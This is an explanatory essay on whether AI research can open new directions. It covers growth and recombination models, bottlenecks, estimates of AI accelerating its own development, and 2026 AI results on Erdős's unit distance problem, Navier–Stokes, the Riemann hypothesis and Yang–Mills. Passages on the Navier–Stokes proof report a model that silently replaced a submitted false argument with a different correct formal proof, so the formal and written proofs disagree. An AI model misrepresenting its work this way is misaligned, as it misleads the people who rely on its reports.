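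A bigger jump would not make the boom last longer. A millionfold increase would raise technology a hundredfold, but growth would still fall back to 2 per cent after about 17 years. A world without AI that kept raising its research effort by 6 per cent a year would overtake the AI world after about 150 years, but by then it would need some 9,000 times as many researchers as it started with, which no human population could supply.

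Even so, technology in this example makes a century of ordinary progress in under seven years, faster than Amodei's forecast for biology. But in the equation, a thousand times as many researchers find a thousand times as much. Copies of one model may duplicate one another's work, and economists allow for this by raising S to a power below 1. If that power is a half, a thousandfold increase has the effect of only a 32-fold one, and technology roughly triples before growth returns to 2 per cent.

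### When better technology pays for more research

Growth fades in this example because S stays fixed after the jump. In Smith's loop, better technology pays for more research. Suppose that research effort is proportional to A^m, where m measures how strongly it responds to better technology. Then:

g = constant × A^(m − b)

The growth rate falls if m is smaller than b, stays constant if they are equal, and rises if m is larger. With b = 3, each doubling of technology must increase research effort eightfold to keep the growth rate constant. If effort increases only fourfold, the growth rate halves with each doubling.

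If each doubling of technology brings sixteen times as much research, the growth rate doubles each time. Starting from growth of 2 per cent a year, technology doubles in 25 years, then in another 12.5, then in about six. In the equation, technology reaches infinity in year 50. Nothing real grows to infinity, so the equation must stop holding before then, but growth might become very fast first.

A country that spends a fixed share of its income on research doubles its research budget when its income doubles. For research effort to rise eightfold, the price of an AI researcher would also have to fall to a quarter of its earlier level. That is plausible, because computing has become cheaper much faster than technology in general has improved. Cheaper chips and bigger data centres could raise research effort by themselves. If they raised it by 30 per cent a year, growth with b = 3 would settle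 at 10 per cent a year for as long as the expansion lasted.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that feed into one another, together with an economic loop in which higher output finances more research. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, or infinite growth in the equations, within six years, though that timing depends on the calibration.

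### Unlimited combinations, limited testing

Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of recombinant growth explains where ideas come from, which these equations don't. It treats new ideas as hybrids of old ones, like the plants a breeder gets by crossing two varieties. A successful hybrid can then become a parent of further hybrids.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a combination can contain any number of ideas, n ideas make 2^n combinations, so 300 ideas make more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Weitzman concluded that people would never run out of combinations to try, so growth might eventually depend on their capacity to turn promising ones into something usable.

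Protein design illustrates the problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of 300 has 20^300 possible sequences. Iyer recounts in *Does AI speed up research* that laboratories had determined about 170,000 protein structures after fifty years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 and its successors brought the number of predicted structures above 200 million. That is over a thousand times as many, but still a negligible fraction of the possible proteins, and a predicted structure doesn't prove that a protein works as a drug. The predictions are valuable mainly because they help researchers choose which proteins to make and test.

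The best combination found also improves slowly as researchers test more. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2023) treats each combination as a recipe whose value is a random draw from a probability distribution. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, extreme values quickly become very rare. Incomes have a fat tail, meaning a few people earn thousands of times the average. Earlier growth models relied on fat-tailed distributions, known as Pareto distributions, to keep growth going.

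Suppose the values of recipes follow an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, with an average of 1. The best of a thousand recipes is worth about 7.5 on average, and the best of a million about 14.4. So testing a thousand times as many recipes doesn't quite double the value of the best one.

Jones proved that growth can continue anyway if the number of draws increases combinatorially. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes and twenty make about a million, so doubling the ingredients nearly doubles the value of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients keeps growing by a steady percentage, so does the value of the best recipe. But drawing a recipe only helps once somebody has found out what it is worth. Twenty ingredients require about a thousand times as many evaluations as ten, and forty require about a million times as many as twenty.

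Researchers don't have to test recipes blindly. A good chemist can rule out most mixtures without testing them, and a system that has read all of chemistry might rule out far more. Smith thinks AI will make nearly all research cross-disciplinary for this reason. He says AI already combines results from distant areas of mathematics that no mathematician would have thought to connect.

It's less certain that distant combinations produce the best ideas. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the mathematics of recombination as well developed but the empirical support as limited and often inconclusive. It cites a 2013 study of 17.9 million papers, in which Brian Uzzi and colleagues found that papers combining knowledge from journals rarely cited together tended to receive more citations. But citations are an imperfect measure of how good an idea is.

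### Bottlenecks

Testing is often a bottleneck, a step that limits research as a whole even when every other step becomes fast or cheap. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made bottlenecks central to a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth. In their models, automation can accelerate growth, sometimes explosively. But if an economy needs certain tasks and cannot improve them much, those tasks limit how fast it grows. Later economists often call these tasks weak links.

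Suppose that a project takes ten months, five for thinking and five for experiments. If thinking becomes free and instantaneous, the project still takes five months, so research only doubles in speed. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

If thinking takes up half of research time (p = 0.5), thinking ten times as fast makes research 1.8 times as fast. Even thinking a billion times as fast makes research just under twice as fast. To make research ten times as fast, as Amodei forecast, AI would have to eliminate at least nine-tenths of the time research takes.

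Smith says AI will basically eliminate the theory bottleneck, but his examples suggest that this may not save much time. He notes that theory is usually a short part of the research cycle, and that Watson and Crick needed only about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. If theory takes one year in five, eliminating it makes research only a quarter faster.

The formula is too pessimistic, though, if researchers can reorganise their work. With unlimited thinking time, they could design better experiments and run fewer of them, or replace some with simulations. Amodei makes this argument. He expects other constraints to hold AI back at first, but thinks it will increasingly use its intelligence to get around them.

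Economists can represent this with a formula in which one input partly substitutes for another. If thinking and experiments matter equally, progress might be proportional to the square root of thinking × experiments. A thousandfold increase in thinking then makes research about 32 times as fast with no extra experiments, and the possible gain has no upper limit. So two formulas can both give thinking half the weight, yet one limits the gain to twofold and the other doesn't limit it at all.

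We don't know which is closer to the truth, even for AI research, where the experiments consist mostly of running computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The answer surely varies between fields. Mathematicians need few experiments, but cleverer analysis can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

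Judgement could be a bottleneck too. Iyer divides empirical research into five stages (taste, data analysis, experimentation, writing and publication) and argues that AI helps least with taste. Publication may also slow down, because AI makes papers easy to write while the number of qualified reviewers stays much the same.

Iyer also describes Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's model of AI research, in which ideas are apples and an AI agent is a robot that picks the low ones cheaply but can't reach the high ones. As of March 2026, they estimated that agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work. Running an agent twice doesn't yield two weeks' worth, because the second run looks for the same improvements as the first.

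METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how much six AI models would gain from extra spending in a public contest, where the goal is to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…* reports that human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, though this figure is very uncertain. Each AI model started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

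This result comes from one task, tested in July 2026, and newer models may do better. But the agents were least competitive at larger budgets, which gives some reason to doubt that more copies of the same agent can make up for ideas it can't come up with.

### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

A feedback loop should be easiest to find in AI research, because better AI can directly improve the next round of research. People call this recursive self-improvement but disagree about what counts. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their models and instead ask whether AI progress could show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning it would keep speeding up without more human researchers or computing power.

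In their main loop, better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. This produces more capable models, which help find still better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, which serves as m in the equation above. Progress accelerates by itself if the loop is strong enough to outweigh b.

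To check whether it is, the economists combined three quantities. The first is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the economists assumed that 1 per cent more effort eventually brings about 1 per cent more efficiency. The second is how much efficiency adds to capability, which they measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient should add 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point increases research effort. They had almost no data on this, so they worked out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

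They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. At the start of that period, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Later, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive, which would be a gain of about 9 per cent per point. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate. To reach 15 per cent per point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

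In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than the one between 9 and 15 per cent.

Newer evidence suggests that AI progress has accelerated at one company, Anthropic. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI now causes most of the acceleration (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies'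 models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubled pace doesn't by itself meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because Anthropic's computing power and staff also kept growing. METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, reports a sceptic's reply that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing faster than its models' capabilities.

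*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that even keeping progress at double its earlier pace would require AI to help researchers more and more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation. Progress in capabilities comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root formula, labour has to become about four to nine times as productive.

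Faster progress then uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in productivity has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the gain needed today is perhaps tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. If researchers became ten times as productive and then stayed at that level, progress would slow again, as it did after the thousandfold jump.

### What these models assume about new directions

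The growth equation represents technology as a single quantity, A. If the Mustang's low drag and the turbojet each raised A by 1 per cent, they would be identical in the equation. We therefore can't use it to determine whether AI researchers would improve existing methods or open new directions.

Recombination models are a little more informative because they distinguish ingredients from recipes. They can describe the Douglas DC-3, which combined existing technologies in one aircraft, but Carnot's question about the limits of any heat engine is harder to see as a recipe. Jones's calculation also draws every recipe from the same distribution, whereas a new framework can change which ingredients researchers know about and how they judge the results.

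In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, overall efficiency depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If a computer spends half its time on each and AI cuts the time for one to almost nothing, the computer works about twice as fast, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A low maximum speed has the same effect, because a program already running at half its maximum can only get twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and think it plausible that AI agents will be good at steady algorithmic gains but worse at major breakthroughs. They leave research taste and vision for future work.

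Their calibration doesn't distinguish refinements from new directions. It uses the record of human research to predict the results of AI research, which assumes that human and AI researchers add to existing knowledge in the same way. But human researchers produced both refinements and new directions, and any estimate of b from that record depends on the mix. The returns to AI research will probably fall faster than the model predicts if AI produces mostly refinements, and more slowly if it finds new directions more easily than people do.

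Suppose a new method appears every 50 years and raises the ceiling on performance fourfold, and engineers take 40 years to reach each new ceiling. Performance then grows by about 2.8 per cent a year on average. If AI cuts the 40 years to one, people get the full benefit of each method 39 years earlier, which is worth a great deal to them. But they then wait 49 years for the next method, so long-run growth is still about 2.8 per cent a year. If AI also cut the time between new methods from 50 years to ten, growth would rise to about 15 per cent a year.

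## What has AI discovered where it matches or surpasses experts?

Mathematics is a good place to look for new ideas from AI because a computer can check a formal proof, and experts can compare a readable one with the literature to see where its ideas came from. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Solving a famous problem doesn't necessarily open a new direction, so in each case we need to know what people supplied and what the AI added.

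### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, since most points have four neighbours and each pair uses two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking a grid. In a grid with a spacing of 1, a point has twelve others exactly 5 away: four along its own row and column, and eight that lie 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other. If the whole grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more directions. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like

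n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the largest possible number of pairs would eventually drop below n^1.01.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and had given it a collection of Erdős's problems. The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. Nine outside mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof, along with their separate reflections (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the Disproof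 of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, 2026).

The construction treats the points of a grid as numbers. The point a steps across and b steps up becomes a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers the Gaussian integers. Moving to a point one unit away means adding a number of length 1. The prime 5 provides such a number, because it factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and

(2 + i) ÷ (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) ÷ 5

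This is the step of 3 across and 4 up in the grid whose spacing Erdős shrank to a fifth. Other primes that factor in this way give more steps, but each prime also needs a finer grid with more points. Erdős used more and more primes, and the extra points cancelled most of the gain.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Adding i is one of many ways to extend the whole numbers, and in larger systems a single prime can split into many factors, which provide many more steps of length 1. The numbers in these larger systems form a lattice in a space of many dimensions instead of a grid in the plane, so the proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and projects them onto a plane. It uses systems in which the chosen steps still have length 1 after the projection.

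To see why this beats the grid, suppose that each enlargement of the number system multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and doubles the number of unit steps from each point. After f enlargements, there are n = 1,000^f points with 2^f unit steps from each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, the number of pairs one unit apart grows like n^1.1, and the exponent stays at 1.1 however large n becomes. The real gain is much smaller, but it also comes from the number of points and the number of steps per point both growing exponentially.

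The argument would fail if the numbers in larger number systems were so spread out that the extra steps no longer helped. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of number systems that avoid this problem.

### How new was the idea?

Alon and colleagues write in their abstract that the argument relies crucially on ideas that go back to Golod and Shafarevich, to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Other researchers had already used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Of the five kinds of novelty, the proof comes closest to applying a known method to a problem where nobody had used it.

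But carrying it over was difficult. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system. Every such system gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of ever larger ones. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems. He thought of letting their size grow, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can explore such difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

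Arul Shankar gave the AI the most credit for originality. The record of its reasoning showed that the model tried ideas from many areas of mathematics, mostly to find a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture. He concluded that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Noga Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement and noted that many excellent researchers had tried and failed. Daniel Litt considered it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that was exciting in itself.

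Thomas Bloom was more reserved. He was less surprised once he learned that the AI had found a counterexample rather than a proof, and even less so when he saw that the counterexample generalised Erdős's construction. Few people were likely to find it, because a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory.

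Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that people with the nine authors' expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time the nine spent studying the AI's proof, if somebody had brought them together to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do so. If she is right, the problem stayed open partly because knowledge was divided among specialists, which is the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones described. The model's training covered enough of both fields for it to connect them by itself.

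Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how large an idea a proof needs. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints from which they could reconstruct the proof. If the hints contain k bits of information, someone without them could try all 2^k possibilities. Gowers therefore takes the difficulty to be roughly

2^k + t

where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hints. Ten bits allow about a thousand possibilities, and forty bits about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. Another, which Sawin suggested, would be to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the full series would be fairly short. He guesses that it would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture by Erdős, which relied on several surprising ideas.

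This plausibly explains what AI did well in May. It knew a great deal and could keep trying unlikely approaches, so it could find an idea that needed only a few hints. Gowers doesn't expect AI to stay limited to such ideas. He saw no clear sign that it searches less efficiently than people, and he bet that it would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away.

Mathematicians quickly improved the result. Sawin showed that one prime was enough, where the model had used several. The simplified proof gives an exponent only about 6 × 10^−38 above 1, but OpenAI reports that a refinement by Sawin raises the exponent to 1.014. Even with that exponent, the formula guarantees only about 1.5n pairs when n is a trillion points, fewer than an ordinary grid provides, so the new arrangements improve on the grid only for enormous n.

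It's less clear that the proof opened a new direction. Sawin tried to extend the method to two related problems and found serious obstacles in both. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof improves our understanding of geometry. The proof shows that number theory is more useful in geometry than people suspected, and he expects number theorists to examine other geometric problems. But it doesn't introduce the powerful geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

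### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, but mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed could become infinite somewhere within a finite time, which is called blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

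The official problem can be solved either by proving that flows without an outside force always stay smooth or by finding a flow that blows up. An outside force, such as a propeller's, may act on the flow that blows up, as long as the force is smooth.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to two Spanish-based mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were using computers to simulate a possible blowup and then proving that numerical errors couldn't have caused it. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa used an approach that needed no computer. He and Córdoba built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them into a solution that blows up.

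Their difficulty was that the combined force was no longer smooth. Adding infinitely many smooth waves can likewise produce a jagged curve. If each wave is half as high as the one before but has four times as many ripples, it is twice as steep. The total height stays finite, but the resulting curve has no definite slope anywhere. By 2023 the pair had used their layers to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but only with a rough force.

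In a personal collaboration, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year using AI models to extend this work. By mid-August 2026 they had obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations. According to one of their related papers, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude identified the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced it, then generated an overly complicated version of the new result. The human authors simplified that version using many ideas of their own.

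OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's attempt, which began on 1 September after OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The company assigned groups of agents to every version of each open Millennium problem, and to some easier ones. About 100 agents spent roughly 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup without any outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others.

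A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the start. If that many ran the whole time, their combined running time was about a century. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to produce and check a formal proof. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. People chose the problem, directed the effort and decided which results to share between groups, while the agents, by OpenAI's account, did the mathematics.

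Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention either of them. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, called them the heroes of the story. On this evidence, the new method came from two people who had abandoned the dominant approach. AI then made the force smooth, a difficult step that they had not managed.

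There is also a dispute over how independently OpenAI's system found that step. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI's models learned from them. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication and accessed no specific user data. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. Even the rumour was a hint in Gowers's sense, because it suggested that such a problem was within reach.

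### A correct theorem with an unread proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). But the written proof is 166 pages long, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think any person had completely verified it.

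In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the formal proof doesn't match the written one. In one lemma, the written proof assumes control over four more derivatives of a function than the result requires, while the formal version assumes five. Derivatives measure how quickly a function changes. Controlling five is a stronger assumption than controlling four, so the formal lemma proves less. Another part reaches a different bound by a different argument.

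Such mismatches can arise when a model repairs or replaces an argument while translating it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a correct formal proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the computer accepted it even though the submitted argument was wrong.

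Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the formal code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem is better supported than the published explanation of it.

Other mathematicians need an explanation of a solution to reuse its ideas in new directions. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians say they haven't learned much from the AI's solution. People may learn more once they have digested it.

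Many mathematicians also cared more about whether blowup can happen without an outside force. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that it can. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the result had not yet received official recognition (*אחרי סערת OpenAI*, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and Riemann suggested that all of them, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. If they do, mathematicians can estimate much more precisely how many primes lie below a given number.

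In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that more than 66 per cent of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record, from 2020, was about 42 per cent. Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of them do. A staff member with no mathematical training had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and a computer checked a formal version.

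This result improved on the answer to an existing question, and people supplied very little of the mathematics behind it. An independent proof later established the same bounds by a different method, which suggests that the literature contained more than one unexplored way to prove them.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

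The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors, then accepted the proof.

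We know less about who supplied the ideas. Alpöge said he steered the research towards a promising approach (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). He credited Claude with choosing the length of a chain of mathematical constructions he calls theta lifts, which the argument uses (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted that he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The work produced more than 250,000 pages (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

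This may be the strongest candidate for a new method found largely by AI. Many experts had spent little time on the hypothesis because they saw no clear path to a solution, so AI had no nearly finished programme to complete. But certifying a proof doesn't explain it, and until somebody explains this one, we can't tell whether it contains a powerful new idea or a very long combination of known ones. The mathematician Héctor Pasten said that a correct and understood proof could complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

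The complete unit distance proof takes only a few pages for readers who know the number theory, and Victor Wang notes that this made it fairly easy to check. Sawin could work out which parts were unnecessary and how far the method might extend, which nobody can yet do with 17 million lines of code.

### Yang–Mills and the October results

In September, OpenAI said that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 further open problems, and in October it released 722 mathematics manuscripts. The number of results is a poor measure of how many new ideas they contain.

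On 26 October OpenAI announced three more prominent ones. The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had settled it only in three dimensions or fewer, and OpenAI said its proof covers any number. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof holds up, it could lead to new work, because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that faster methods for many other tasks were impossible.

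The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium problems is to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists. Five physicists convened by the company accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the formal proof addressed the right problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released (Mint, *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

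The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist and mathematician who helped write the official problem statement, saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle. He believes "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

If Witten is right, this problem needed more skilled labour rather than a new idea, so it was held up by a shortage of resources, as Whittle's jet engine was. AI can evidently relieve that kind of shortage. The mass gap would better test whether AI can do more, because Witten thinks researchers have no comparable work to build on there. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

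### What people learned from Go

A machine can also lead people to new ideas without explaining anything. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Some of its moves surprised professionals, who later studied how it and other strong programs played.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to judge the quality of each move, and counted a move as novel when it departed from earlier recorded games. After AI surpassed human players, the professionals made better decisions and played novel moves more often. Novelty also became more closely associated with good play.

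This suggests that AI helped experts escape habits they had mistaken for good strategy. But some of the new moves may be copied from the programs. An opening that a program often plays counts as new the first time a person plays it, but not after every professional has learned it. After an initial burst, new moves could therefore become rarer as players converge on the programs' style, much as breakthroughs become rarer when a technology matures.

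Go also has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a player can adopt an odd-looking move because it wins, even without fully understanding why. But mathematicians usually need to understand a method before they can use it on another problem, and laboratory scientists may need months to learn whether a suggestion works.

A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to trace an idea's origin outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had worked out much of the system before Claude worked on it. Outsiders can compare a proof with published papers, but they can't easily see what researchers told a model in private.

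### Chosen problems and unseen failures

Nearly all these successes answered questions that people had already posed. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and a committee chose the Millennium problems because they had gone unsolved for years. AI then had a clear goal, and people already agreed it mattered. A researcher who opens a new direction usually has neither advantage. For example, nobody had listed it as an open problem when Carnot asked how much work heat could yield.

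Successes also reach the public more reliably than failures. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from running systems on entire lists of problems, of which they solved some. People who hear only about the solved problems will overestimate how likely AI is to solve another one.

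Measured success rates help correct this. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run, AI solved 2 of 68 problems, about 3 per cent, on a fixed budget. At that rate, a list of a thousand similar problems would yield about thirty solutions, enough for months of news stories, and about 970 failures. The rate would probably change with a newer model or a larger budget. Even a low rate can be very useful in mathematics, where it is easy to make many attempts and a computer can reject the bad ones, but it is much less useful where testing is slow.

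AI can also choose research questions without being given a list. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a field or a topic and told them to make useful progress, without suggesting any ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but much of the work appeared incremental, and they estimated that a full review would take months. It is unclear how many of the agents' questions were worth asking.

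Gowers writes that solving problems is only part of mathematics, and he guesses that AI will soon also reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The results of 2026 don't yet test this guess very well, because mathematicians have mostly judged AI on problems whose importance they had already decided.

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, expects the bottleneck in mathematics to move from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. On this view, mathematicians will still decide which results matter, even if machines produce most of them. But they may not have time, because AI labs are now publishing proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. A proof can open a new direction only if a person or machine recognises what else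 its ideas could be used for. In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies were harming the subject by treating its problems as benchmarks.

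## Are the research ideas that AI proposes new, and do they hold up?

AI's successes in mathematics have mostly been answers to questions that people had already asked. To open a new direction, a researcher also has to decide what to work on, and no computer can check that choice. Some researchers have therefore asked experts to rate AI ideas one at a time. Others have used AI to generate thousands of ideas and measured how much they differ from one another.

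### Expert ratings of AI ideas

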